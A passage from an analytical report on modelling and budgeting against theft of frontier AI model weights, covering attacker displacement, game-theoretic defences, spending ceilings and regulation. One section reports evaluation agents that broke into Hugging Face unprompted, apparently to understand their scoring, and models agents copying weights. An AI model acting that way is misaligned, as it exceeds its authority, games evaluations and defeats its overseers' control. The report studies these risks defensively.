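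In the bottom row, the attacker gives up if he learns that neither attack will work. They describe this as the defender's lowest-risk case for that reason, but only the probability of an attempt falls, from 100% to 72%. Every attempt he still makes succeeds, so the chance of a successful attack is also 72%, up from 60% when he can learn nothing. A fall in attempted thefts likewise does not prove that the weights are safer.

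Another example shows how past data can mislead. In Brown and Cox's invented record, attackers of two kinds have made 2,111 attacks:

| Share of attacks that succeeded | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Elite attackers | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary attackers | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All attackers | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

A defender who sees only the bottom row will strengthen the defences against A. But B is easier for both kinds of attacker, and A has the higher overall success rate only because elite attackers usually choose it. If the new defences drive everyone to B, the overall success rate will rise from 29% to 49%. Similarly, if the best state teams prefer network intrusions and less capable criminals prefer bribery, intrusions could look more dangerous than bribery in pooled records of attempts to steal weights, even if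 those state teams would find bribery easier.

Ezell objected that toy examples don't prove that the proposed alternatives would work on real problems. Brown and Cox (2011), in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, answer that one counterexample disproves a general claim, and that analysts can't allow for knowledge they don't have. Both answers are sound, but they don't show how often the formula misleads real defenders, and neither article reports a trial in which the alternatives did better. Brown and Cox also cite the psychologist Philip Tetlock's 2005 study to argue that experts predict adversaries slightly worse than random guessing does. In Tetlock's later tournaments, some forecasters clearly beat chance, though not on the secret plans of intelligence agencies.

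The exchange also shows how a high accuracy score can mislead. Ezell had pointed to a military crisis-warning system with a target of 80% accuracy. Its evaluators came close to that target with simple models that relied heavily on past events, but those models missed the start and end of conflicts. Similarly, a model that predicted no theft of frontier weights every year would match the public record so far, but it would miss the first theft.

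The National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) considers multiplying the components of risk suitable for floods and earthquakes, where DHS's models were near the state of the art, but not for terrorism. It says interdependent estimates could in principle capture correlations between the components, but not how a choice that affects one component changes the others.

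This suggests a modest improvement to FAIR for weight theft. For each defence the developer is considering, an analyst can ask experts to estimate how many attempts attackers would make and how often they would succeed, assuming attackers have had a year to notice the defence. This accounts for one round of response, but not for both sides continuing to adapt.

### A control that attackers can go around

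In the worked example, suppose that the 5% success rate of OC4 attackers comes from breaking into the network, and that a new control cuts it to 1%. With two attempts a year, the control appears to prevent 0.08 thefts. But if the same attackers can recruit an insider and succeed 4% of the time, they will switch, and the control will prevent only 0.02. If a share s of them switch, the number of thefts prevented is:

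0.08 − 0.06s

If half switch, the control prevents 0.05 thefts a year. Across all three attacker classes, the chance of at least one theft in the year falls from 21% to 15% if nobody switches and to 20% if everybody does.

A control can still prevent thefts when attackers switch methods, because the new method may be slower or harder. If recruiting an insider takes twice as long as a network intrusion, attackers can make only one attempt a year, and the control prevents 0.06 thefts even with complete displacement. Some attackers may lack the language skills or local contacts to recruit anyone. Others may fear that a failed recruitment attempt will expose them.

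Attackers can also switch to another developer. The first developer then gets the full benefit of its security control, but the public benefits little if the other developer's model is equally dangerous. A regulator who added up the thefts that each company claimed to have prevented would count many that had only shifted to another company.

Most of the good evidence on displacement comes from ordinary crime. In 2009, Guerette and Bowers reviewed 102 evaluations of crime-prevention projects. They found displacement in about a quarter of the cases where researchers had looked for it, and about as often, crime fell in neighbouring places too. An agency with orders to obtain a particular model is less likely to give up than a car thief who meets a better lock, so an analyst should probably assume much more displacement for OC4 and OC5 than for opportunistic criminals.

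Some asset-protection methods account for attackers moving to other targets when a defender invests in security. *Risk Analysis for Critical Asset Protection* (McGill, Ayyub and Kaminskiy, 2007) does this when estimating the likelihood of each threat, but its approach still requires a view of what makes a target attractive.

### Models that predict the response

Game theorists model this situation as a Stackelberg game, in which the developer (the leader) commits to a defence and the thief (the follower) observes it before responding. To solve the game, the analyst works out the thief's best response to each possible defence, then picks the defence that leaves the developer best off after that response.

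Suppose the developer can strengthen the network, strengthen its checks on insiders, or divide its effort between them:

| Defence (illustration only) | Network success rate | Insider success rate | OC4 thefts a year if nobody switches | OC4 thefts a year if all take the easier route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 5% | 4% | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Network only | 1% | 4% | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Insiders only | 5% | 1% | 0.10 | 0.10 |
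| Effort divided | 2% | 2% | 0.04 | 0.04 |

If attackers' behaviour is assumed to be fixed, the defender does best to put all its effort into protecting the network, but in the game it does better to divide that effort, because attackers will use whichever route remains easier.

The leader can also commit to a random pattern. Since 2007, Los Angeles airport has used software based on these games to vary when and where it sets up road checkpoints, so that watching them for weeks doesn't reveal a safe time to attack. A developer could schedule audits of staff access in the same way.

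A Stackelberg game requires the analyst to know which routes the thief has, what he can observe and what he values. An agency that cares more about secrecy than speed might reject the insider route at 4% and stay with the network route at 1%. Analysts can include several types of attacker, each with its own goals and probability, but they must again ask experts for probabilities about adversaries.

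Attacker-defender optimisation requires less knowledge of motives because it assumes that the attacker will do as much damage as possible. One of the alternatives that the National Research Council proposed in 2008 has three stages. The defender invests where the attacker can see it, the attacker responds, and the defender then limits the damage with whatever the investment has provided. In symbols, the defender solves:

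min over d of [ max over a of ( min over r of L(d, a, r) ) ]

L is the loss, d the investment, a the attack and r the defender's reaction. For stolen weights, the reaction might include cutting a network connection during the transfer or warning software makers about flaws the model can find.

The analyst needs to know what attackers can do and how much harm each attack would cause, but not how likely they are to choose it. For weight theft, the method can't compare controls if a top-priority OC5 operation would succeed against every affordable defence, because the worst loss is then the same whatever the developer buys. In that case, the analyst has to limit the attacker to a stated class, such as OC4, and treat OC5 separately.

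FlipIt, a game that researchers at the security company RSA introduced in 2012, deals with repeated, hidden break-ins. Two players compete for control of a resource, such as an administrator's account. Either can take control at any time by paying a cost, and neither sees when the other has moved. If both move at regular intervals from random starting points, and the defender moves at least as often as the attacker, the attacker's share of the time in control is:

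defender's interval ÷ (2 × attacker's interval)

Suppose an intruder regains access every 60 days and the developer replaces all its credentials every 30 days. On average, the intruder has access for 15 of every 60 days, or 25% of the time. At Dean's rate of 2 terabytes a month, he needs about 30 days of access in total. If he can resume an interrupted transfer, the theft would take around four months. If the developer replaced its credentials every 15 days, it would take about eight months, and a lawful open model might have caught up by then. A predictable schedule would help an intruder who learned it, because he could break in just after each replacement.

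The analyst needs to know how often the attacker can regain access and at what cost. The FlipIt model suits accounts and servers, which a developer can take back, but not weights that someone has already copied.

### When a simple rate is enough

Khouzani, Malacaria and colleagues distinguish "passive" threats, in which the number of attempts doesn't depend on the defender's plan, from "reactive" ones, in which attackers adapt to it. An ordinary frequency model works well for passive threats, such as a criminal sending the same fraudulent email to a million addresses, so there is no need to model the attacker's response to the defence. The attacker hasn't studied the victim, one company's defences hardly affect his income, and there are usually enough attempts to count.

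Most attacks by amateurs and much everyday crime against AI developers belong in this group, as does the theft of a laptop by someone who doesn't know what is on it. Insiders are harder to place. A researcher who copies files in anger on the day of her dismissal may not have considered the monitoring, whereas one who has planned for months may know exactly which transfers trigger an alert.

Whether attackers respond to a defence can also change with time. A new email filter may stop nearly all of this month's fraud because criminals haven't noticed it, but if thousands of companies install it, criminals will write messages that get through. An analyst can therefore use last year's fraud rate to predict next month's rate with more confidence than next year's.

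### Falling attack costs

Attackers also change for reasons unrelated to any one developer's defences. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures the length of cybersecurity tasks that AI models can complete on their own, based on how long human experts would take. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, reports that its estimate of the time this length takes to double fell from eight months in November 2025 to 4.7 months in February 2026. Two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, substantially exceeded both trends, but AISI doesn't know whether they mark the start of a faster trend.

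The February figure is based on 80% reliability and a limit of 2.5 million tokens per model, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes a separate study by the research firm Lyptus, which tested ten professional security experts for comparison and found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024. Over a year, task length increases almost threefold if it doubles every eight months, more than fourfold at 5.7 months and almost sixfold at 4.7 months.

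According to AISI, Mythos Preview succeeds 73% of the time on expert-level hacking puzzles, which no model could complete before April 2025, but each puzzle tests specific skills in isolation. To test whole attacks, AISI uses simulated networks called cyber ranges. One, "The Last Ones", simulates a company network that takes 32 steps to compromise. AISI explains that the ranges start after the attacker has gained access to the network, and that they lack active defenders, defensive software and any penalty for setting off an alert. Their results are therefore evidence about the middle of an attack tree, not about getting the weights out.

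The security firm Irregular found a similar limit in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026). It judged that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems but saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. Astra scored 52% on tests of evasion, compared with 51% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. If models' ability to evade detection continues to improve more slowly than their ability to find flaws, AI will increase the danger to poorly protected suppliers first, and attackers may go through them to reach the developer.

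None of these trends can go straight into a loss estimate, because a sixfold increase in task length doesn't mean six times as many thefts. An analyst has to decide how it changes the number of attempts and the success rate for each class of attacker. The cost of ignoring the trend is easier to calculate. The worked example starts at 0.24 thefts a year:

| Theft rate (illustration only) | Chance of a theft within one year | Within three years |
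|---|---|---|
| Halves every year | 16% | 26% |
| Stays constant | 21% | 51% |
| Doubles every year | 29% | 91% |

The rate could also fall, because defenders can use the same models to find flaws in their own software. Suppose a developer's systems contain ten flaws that could lead to the weights. The developer finds and repairs each with a probability of 90%, and an attacker finds each with a probability of 30%. The chance that the attacker finds at least one unrepaired flaw is:

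1 − (1 − 0.10 × 0.30)^10 = 26%

If AI raises only the attacker's chance, to 60%, the result is 46%. If it also raises the developer's chance to 97%, the result is 17%, which is lower than before AI helped either side.

Defenders have advantages in the search for software flaws. They have the source code and logs, can start before the software is in use, and may get the best models earlier. AISI found in 2025 that open-weight models, which criminals can run unobserved, were six to ten months behind the leading models on cyber tasks. By July 2026 the gap had narrowed, which gives defenders less time to repair flaws, although AISI doesn't assume that open models will match the most recent advances as quickly. Repairing software flaws also doesn't prevent an intelligence agency from recruiting a developer's employees.

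### When the intruder is an AI agent

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to attack it. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, investigated and concluded that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to understand how the evaluation's scoring worked.

Models of human attackers are poorly suited to such an event. FAIR's account of attackers' motives doesn't fit an agent that pursues a better score, because the agent may not care about the weights' resale value or fear prison. A Stackelberg game requires the modeller to specify the attacker's goals, but OpenAI hadn't foreseen what these agents would pursue. RAND classifies attackers by staff, time and money, but an agent working inside a developer may combine an employee's access with a professional hacker's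 skill and need only some computing time.

A count of opportunities is a better starting point than a theory of motive. The expected number of thefts a year by a developer's own agents is:

number of runs × chance that a run tries to copy the weights × chance that the attempt succeeds

Suppose a developer makes a million agent runs a year, one in 100,000 tries to copy the weights, and 1% of those attempts succeed. That adds 0.1 thefts a year, as many as all the OC4 attackers add in the worked example. If the developer made ten times as many runs without improving its controls, agents would add one theft a year. The runs aren't independent, because copies of one model tend to behave alike and may help one another, so thefts could come in clusters. A copy that an agent moved to another of the developer's servers would do far less harm than one that reached the open internet.

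Estimating losses from weight theft resembles how engineers estimate losses from accidents, but an attacker looks for ways around obstacles, so blocking one route can shift the attack to another. Attacker-defender optimisation is still useful because it depends on what the attacker can do, regardless of motive.

Developers can also run experiments on their own agents, which they can't do with a foreign intelligence service. They can place fake weights on a simulated network, run an agent thousands of times and count how often it tries to copy them. If it made no attempts in 10,000 runs, the rule of three would give a 95% upper bound of about 1 attempt in 3,300 runs. At a million runs a year, that rate would still allow about 300 attempts. The bound also applies to real work only if agents behave the same way there as in the test.

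## From a loss estimate to a security budget

A loss estimate can help a developer decide whether a defence is worth its price. Take the network control that cuts the success rate of OC4 attackers from 5% to 1%, and suppose that it costs $100 million a year. (The price is an invention for illustration, like the rest of the worked example.) The argument for buying it has four premises:

1. Without the control, theft is frequent and costly enough to produce a large expected loss.
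2. The control would remove a large part of that loss.
3. The control costs less than the loss it would remove.
4. Whoever pays for the control would otherwise bear the loss.

If all four are true, a developer that cares only about average outcomes should buy the control.

### One control, three verdicts

The control prevents 0.08 thefts a year if OC4 attackers keep attacking the network. At an average private loss of $1.61 billion per theft, it saves the developer $129 million a year, which is $29 million more than it costs. That margin is thin enough that if the attackers made one attempt a year instead of two, the control would save only $64 million and the developer should not buy it. If only the first theft counted, it would save about $105 million. The calculations below count every theft in full because simple multiplication makes it easier to see which inputs matter.

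The second premise depends on whether attackers respond to the control by switching methods. If every OC4 attacker turns to recruiting insiders, the control prevents only 0.02 thefts a year. The fourth premise depends on whether anyone counts the external loss, which averages $1.33 billion per theft.

| Assumptions (illustration only) | Thefts prevented per year | Private saving | Saving including external loss |
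|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody switches | 0.08 | $129 million | $235 million |
| Everybody switches | 0.02 | $32 million | $59 million |
| Everybody switches, and 1 theft in 100 leads to a catastrophe, not 1 in 1,000 | 0.02 | $32 million | $239 million |

If the control costs $100 million, it is worth buying in the first row and not in the second, whether or not external loss is counted. In the third row, it is worth buying only if external loss is counted. The decision therefore depends mainly on the share of attackers who switch and the chance that a theft leads to a catastrophe. Analysts know least about these two inputs, since nobody has measured how spies respond when a developer protects its weights better, and no stolen frontier model is known to have caused a catastrophe. Better evidence about the developer's own losses would matter less. If the average private loss were 50% larger, the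 control would still save the developer only $48 million in the second row.

The estimated saving of $239 million may also be too high for this control, because it is based on the average external loss across all thieves and the control stops only OC4 thefts. In the example, a model stolen by OC4 attackers has a 3% chance of spreading, compared with 10% on average. If catastrophes happen only when a model spreads, the chance of one after an OC4 theft is 3 in 1,000 rather than 1 in 100. The saving would then be about $94 million, slightly less than the control costs.

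### The 37% ceiling

A developer also needs to know how much to spend on security in total. *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (Gordon and Loeb, 2002) derives a limit on what a company should spend to protect a set of information. The model applies to spending on top of existing protection (*A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks*, 2025).

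The result depends on diminishing returns. Let E be the expected yearly loss before any new spending and z the new spending per year. Suppose that each extra dollar removes the same fraction of whatever loss remains. Then:

remaining expected loss = E × e^(−kz)

The constant k measures how effective the spending is. The developer should keep spending until the last dollar prevents exactly one dollar of loss:

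k × E × e^(−kz) = 1

Solving for z and dividing by E gives the best budget as a share of the expected loss:

z ÷ E = ln(kE) ÷ (kE)

The right-hand side is largest when kE equals e, about 2.72, where it equals 1/e, or about 36.8%. The best budget is therefore never more than about 37% of the expected loss, however effective the spending is.

In the worked example, the expected private loss is $386 million a year, so the ceiling is about $142 million. (It would be $126 million if only the first theft counted.) The best budget is often well below the ceiling:

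| Cost of halving the expected loss (illustration only) | Best new spending per year | Share of expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| $500 million | $0 | 0% |
| $200 million | $84 million | 22% |
| $100 million | $142 million | 37% |
| $50 million | $121 million | 31% |
| $10 million | $47 million | 12% |

The developer is better off accepting the risk when security is very expensive. A small budget prevents nearly all the loss when security is very cheap, so spending more gains little. The 37% is a maximum, and a chief of security who treated it as a target would usually overspend.

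For any given starting vulnerability, the formula above belongs to one of the two families of curves that Gordon and Loeb studied. In the other family, spending z on security divides the chance of a breach by (αz + 1)^β, where α and β measure how effective the spending is. The most a company should spend is then (β ÷ (β + 1))^(β + 1) of the expected loss, which is 25% when β is 1 and approaches 37% as β grows.

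They also found that a company should not always spend the most on its most vulnerable information. In the family used above, very vulnerable information is extremely expensive to protect. In one of their numerical examples, with $400,000 at stake, spending is worthwhile only if an attack's chance of success is between about 10% and 70%. Applied to weights, this reasoning could lead a developer to spend its money on stopping OC4 attackers and do nothing about OC5 operations, which might be sensible for the company but alarm its government.

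### When the ceiling does not hold

Gordon and Loeb left open whether the 37% limit applies to every smooth curve with diminishing returns. Willemson, in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, showed that it doesn't. He considered threats that a company can eliminate completely by spending an amount b, with the chance of a breach falling as:

v × (1 − z ÷ b)^k

Here v is the chance that an attack succeeds before any new spending, and k now sets the shape of the curve. The best budget can be as high as ((k − 1) ÷ k)^(k − 1) of the expected loss. Under smoothness conditions close to the original ones, k must be greater than 2, so the share can approach 50%. Without one technical condition, k can fall almost to 1 and the share can approach 100%. Each dollar then reduces the risk by nearly as much as the one before, until no risk is left. If it cost $380 million on those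 terms to eliminate a $386 million expected loss, the developer should spend almost all of the $380 million.

According to Willemson, Kjell Hausken had already found counterexamples, but by departing much further from the original model. Hausken used curves such as the logistic, an S-shaped curve in which early spending has little effect and later spending has a large one. That shape may suit weight theft better than steady diminishing returns, because disconnecting nine of the ten network links to the weights may barely slow an intruder who can use the tenth. Suppose complete isolation costs $300 million a year and removes 90% of the $386 million expected loss, but partial isolation does nothing. The developer should then spend the full $300 million, or 78% of the expected loss, because it prevents $348 million of losses.

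The ceiling is still useful despite these counterexamples. *Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016) notes that the mathematicians Marc Lelarge and Yuliy Baryshnikov extended it to a large class of curves. It is a reasonable default for measures that a developer can buy gradually, such as more monitoring staff or faster repair of software flaws. It is a poor guide to spending on a new data centre, which provides no protection until it is built. Gordon and Loeb said that the ceiling depends on having no new fixed costs.

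They also held the number of attacks constant. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) adds an attacker who weighs costs and gains. It finds that the defender's best investment may be as large as the whole potential loss, and that the investment recommended under the original model is generally too low. Displacement lowers the value of the network control, but a defence that persuaded attackers to give up would be worth more than the estimate from a model with a constant number of attacks.

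The original model covers a single period, so it cannot show whether it is worth delaying spending. *Cyber-Security Investment in the Context of Disruptive Technologies* (2021) extends it to several periods and finds that a technological shift could lower the best level of spending. For instance, a developer might regret buying expensive monitoring equipment a year before AI agents could do the same job.

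For weight theft, the most important limitation of Gordon and Loeb's model is that they did not intend it for catastrophic losses. They also excluded national and public assets, and assumed a company that is indifferent to risk. A company that fears ruin should spend more than the formula indicates. If the expected loss has no upper bound, as in Weitzman's argument, a limit of 37% of that loss does not cap spending.

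### Losses that fall on other people

In 2015 Gordon, Loeb and two co-authors added external loss, which is what a breach costs everyone other than the company, to the model. They applied the limit on security spending to the sum of the company's loss and the external loss. In the worked example, this raises the expected loss from $386 million to $706 million a year, and the limit from $142 million to $260 million.

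The best security budget doesn't necessarily rise in proportion to the expected loss. Suppose again that $100 million halves the expected loss. A developer that counts only its own losses should spend $142 million. Counting the public's losses as well would raise the best budget to $229 million. The $87 million difference is the underinvestment, meaning the worthwhile security that the developer has no financial reason to buy. If 1 theft in 100 led to a catastrophe, the total expected loss would be about four times as large, but because of diminishing returns, the best budget would less than double, to $431 million.

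Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* gives two reasons why developers buy less security than society needs. The first is that they bear only a fraction of the potential harm. If a foreign government plants hidden flaws in a company's models for use in a future war, the company's profits don't suffer in peacetime. The second is competition, because a company that spends heavily on security loses ground to rivals that don't. Even a developer that wants to protect the public could lose the market if it were the only one spending heavily.

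Making developers legally responsible for external loss would narrow the gap. If courts made the developer in the example pay half of that loss, its best budget would rise from $142 million to $192 million. *Cybersecurity Investment Guidance* (Farrow and Szanton, 2016) uses legal cases to examine how large external effects are and how far the legal system makes companies bear them. Liability works worst for the most harmful weight thefts, because limited liability caps what a company can pay at what it is worth.

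Governments can instead require security directly. In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues at RAND (2025) studied seven American systems for enforcing security standards, and found that the systems' founders had believed market forces alone would not produce adequate safeguards. They compare four approaches for AI: standards enforced by the government, approval of developers that want federal contracts, certification run by the industry, and voluntary cooperation. They expect government-enforced standards to achieve the most security and impose the heaviest burden. But they rate the burden as high, medium or low, not in dollars, so a regulator can't use the ratings to check whether a standard would cost more than the harm it prevents.

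### What higher security would cost

The third premise requires an estimate of what security costs, and few have been published. No public estimate appears to exist for moving a frontier developer from SL3 to SL4. RAND describes the measures at each level but doesn't give their total cost. For SL5, Nevo gives a rough figure of "tens of billions" in funding for full-scale facilities. He proposes that the US government own these facilities and run them in partnership with companies, after testing the design in small pilot facilities.

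Even this figure is hard to use, because Nevo doesn't say how much of it is for security. A $20 billion facility that lasted ten years would cost $2 billion a year if spread evenly, nearly three times the total expected loss in the worked example. But much of the money would buy processors, buildings and power that a developer needs anyway. If security made up only a tenth of the cost, it would come to $200 million a year. A facility that prevented 90% of OC4 and OC5 thefts would save $290 million a year in private losses, or $529 million including external losses. Whether SL5 looks worth the money therefore depends on security's share of the cost, which nobody has published.

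The SL5 requirements give some idea of where the costs would arise. The first draft of *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, March 2026), written with help from security staff at AI companies and former government officials, covers measures that developers would need to plan years ahead. The weights would sit in "weight enclaves", separate areas inside SL5's disconnected network, each with its own physical cap on outgoing data. The buildings would follow the construction rules for US government rooms that hold secret intelligence, with continuous walls, no wireless devices and double-doored entrances. Two authorised people would always have to be present.

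Some of the necessary hardware doesn't exist yet. The draft calls for AI processors that protect the model even when an attacker controls the computer around them or tampers with the chip. According to Thiergart and colleagues, current commercial processors don't offer this protection, and new security features take years to develop, so developers need to approach chip makers while designs can still be changed.

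The draft's restrictions would also slow research. Staff could not write and run code interactively inside a weight enclave, because all code would need testing and a cryptographic signature first. Transfers too large for the outgoing data limit would have to move between sites on encrypted disks, which Thiergart and colleagues say might make it infeasible to train one model across several data centres. To reduce the slowdown, they would allow AI-run experiments in confined areas outside the enclaves.

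Lost research time could easily cost more than the equipment. The developer in the example earns $15 billion a year in profit from its model. If the restrictions reduced that by 1%, they would cost $150 million a year, more than the whole price of the network control. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect the two highest levels of protection for algorithmic insights to reshape how organisations work, partly by limiting researchers' travel and communication. They think security will conflict less with productivity when protecting weights, which a company can keep in one place.

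Long lead times also affect the decision. The group behind the draft wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of choosing to do so. A developer can pay for this preparation without yet paying for SL5 itself. Suppose preparation costs $100 million, there is a 1 in 5 chance the developer will later need SL5, and each year without it would then add $500 million to the expected loss. If preparation cuts the wait from three years to six months, it saves $1.25 billion if the need arises, or $250 million on average. A developer that looked only at this year's expected loss would miss that benefit.

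Money may not be enough to reach the highest level of security. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private companies can vet staff well enough without government help, and Nevo argues that a highly secure AI data centre is unlikely to be built without public support. If the government pays, the fourth premise is easier to satisfy, because the public bears the external loss. But taxpayers would also be protecting the developer's profits, which is an argument for making the developer pay a share.

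### Asking what would have to be true

When analysts can't estimate an input, they can use break-even analysis to work out what value it would need for a defence to pay for itself. John Mueller and Mark Stewart applied this method to American spending against terrorism. In 2011 they estimated that homeland security spending had risen by about $75 billion a year since the 2001 attacks. If the extra measures cut the risk by 45% and a typical attack cost $100 million, the spending would have been worthwhile only if about 1,667 attacks a year, more than four a day, would otherwise have succeeded.

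For the $100 million network control, the break-even values are:

- If only private loss counts, the control pays for itself as long as no more than about 30% of OC4 attackers switch to insiders.
- If external loss counts too, it pays for itself as long as no more than about 77% switch.
- If everybody switches and external loss counts, it pays for itself only if at least 1 theft in about 330 leads to a catastrophe.

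Break-even analysis works best when the required value is clearly implausible, such as four large terrorist attacks a day. People who disagree about the true rate of terrorism can still agree that it is lower than that. The method helps much less when the break-even value is one that experts consider plausible. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100 learns little from hearing that the control breaks even at 1 in 330.

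The answer also depends on the size of attack the analyst chooses. If each attack cost $1 billion, the number that Mueller and Stewart's method requires would fall from 1,667 to 167. Similarly, a developer could make almost any defence of its weights look extravagant by measuring it only against thefts that stay secret and do little damage.

### Limits on risk

A regulator can set a risk threshold, which is a level of expected harm or a probability of disaster that no developer may exceed. Anterola and colleagues report that Koessler and others recommended in 2024 that thresholds for AI misuse be measured in expected harm. The thresholds would help determine which capabilities should trigger stronger safeguards, but would not be the only basis for each release decision.

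A harm threshold can be turned into a security requirement. For example, the $1 billion figure in California's and New York's laws could serve as a yearly limit on the expected harm a developer may cause. Anterola and colleagues estimate that open weights at the level of Mythos Preview would add $135.8 billion a year in cyber harm. If a thief published the weights of an unreleased model and the exposure window lasted four months, the harm would be about $45 billion. To stay within the limit, the developer would have to keep the yearly chance of a theft followed by publication below 2.2%. That chance is about 2.4% in the worked example, so the developer would narrowly fail.

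If the calculation includes only the harm that depends on frontier abilities, about $36 billion a year, the limit rises to roughly 8% and the same developer easily meets it. A threshold is therefore no more certain than the harm estimate used to set it. Its advantage is that the regulator chooses the limit openly and applies it to every company, including those that would lose little from a theft.

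The limits in state law are also hard to compare with a yearly expected loss, since California's casualty and damage limits apply to a single incident. Anterola and colleagues compare their yearly totals with the $1 billion limit only as a guide to scale, because most of the harm they estimate comes from many small crimes that would never reach it individually. An epidemic costing $1 trillion would exceed the limit a thousandfold, but if it has a 1 in 5,000 chance of happening each year, the expected harm is only $200 million a year. A regulator who worries about such events also needs a limit on their probability.

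### Everything reasonably practicable

British safety law requires employers to reduce risks as far as is reasonably practicable. In a 1949 case about a collapse in a coal mine, the Court of Appeal explained that an employer may refuse a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. Employers must therefore take a precaution even if it costs somewhat more than its expected benefit.

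The rule could reverse the decision on the network control. If every attacker switches and external loss counts, the control saves $59 million a year at a cost of $100 million, or 1.7 times the saving. It would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test, but a regulator who defined "grossly disproportionate" as more than three times the benefit would require it. This bias towards safety makes sense when the people at risk are not those who save money by leaving out a control, and when the benefit may be larger than anyone can show.

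The rule works less well in a young industry, where nobody has established what is practicable. A developer knows far more than its regulator about what a measure would cost and how much it would slow research, and has an incentive to exaggerate both. The rule could also permit a very dangerous activity if every further precaution were extremely expensive. British regulators address this last problem by setting upper limits on some risks, which employers must stay within whatever the cost.

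### Choosing a defence that survives disagreement

Researchers at RAND developed robust decision-making for problems with deep uncertainty. Analysts can use it without agreeing on probabilities. They simulate each option in many possible futures, look for the conditions in which it fails, and prefer options that do reasonably well in most of those futures.

The worked example has a natural alternative to the network control. Dividing the effort between the network and insiders prevents 0.06 thefts a year whether or not attackers switch. Suppose that this also costs $100 million. The table shows the yearly saving, including external loss, after subtracting that cost:

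| Possible future (illustration only) | Network only | Effort divided |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody switches; catastrophe after 1 theft in 1,000 | $135 million | $76 million |
| Everybody switches; catastrophe after 1 theft in 1,000 | −$41 million | $76 million |
| Nobody switches; catastrophe after 1 theft in 100 | $855 million | $616 million |
| Everybody switches; catastrophe after 1 theft in 100 | $139 million | $616 million |

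Dividing the effort is worthwhile in all four futures, so people who disagree about both displacement and catastrophe can still agree to buy it. If attackers do not switch, they would give up $59 million or $239 million a year by dividing the effort, depending on which view of catastrophe is right. The developer may refuse to pay because its own saving is $97 million, slightly less than the cost.

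The main objection is that analysts choose which futures to include. Almost any defence will look essential if they add a future in which every theft causes a catastrophe, and cheap defences will look sufficient if they leave out severe futures. Analysts can hide a judgement about probability in that choice, and readers may notice it less easily than an explicit number. The method is most useful when, as here, it identifies an option that few people would regret.

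### Fixed security levels

Developers mostly use a simpler rule in their published safety policies, stating in advance that a model with certain dangerous abilities must have a certain level of protection. Nobody has to estimate the loss for each model, and staff can prepare before the model is finished. An auditor can also check whether a restricted interface exists much more easily than whether a theft would cost $1 billion or $3 billion.

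Someone still has to choose the security level. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reviewed a version of Anthropic's policy that predates the company's February 2026 rewrite. That version required protection against most attackers, including criminal groups, corporate spies and employees, and anticipated a higher standard against states. The paper objected that Anthropic indicated only vaguely what resources that protection should receive and set no measurable target for how well it should work. Nevo made a similar complaint about an earlier Google DeepMind framework, which called for only SL2, a level not meant to stop criminal syndicates or insiders, for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties.

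Companies with different triggers can also treat similar models differently. Anterola and colleagues compare two models from April 2026. GPT-5.5 completed a simulated attack on a company network in 2 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI classified it as "High" risk under its framework and added safeguards. Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed the same attack in 6 of 10 attempts but triggered nothing under Anthropic's policy, which had no threshold for cyber abilities. Anterola and colleagues propose that both companies use any complete success in that test as a trigger, with a fixed computing budget and enough attempts to rule out error.

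A company can also change its own rule when following it becomes expensive. California's SB 53 penalises a developer for failing to follow its published framework, but doesn't require the framework to meet a shared minimum. A developer that expects its next model to need SL4 protections can therefore revise its framework before the model is ready if those protections would cost too much.
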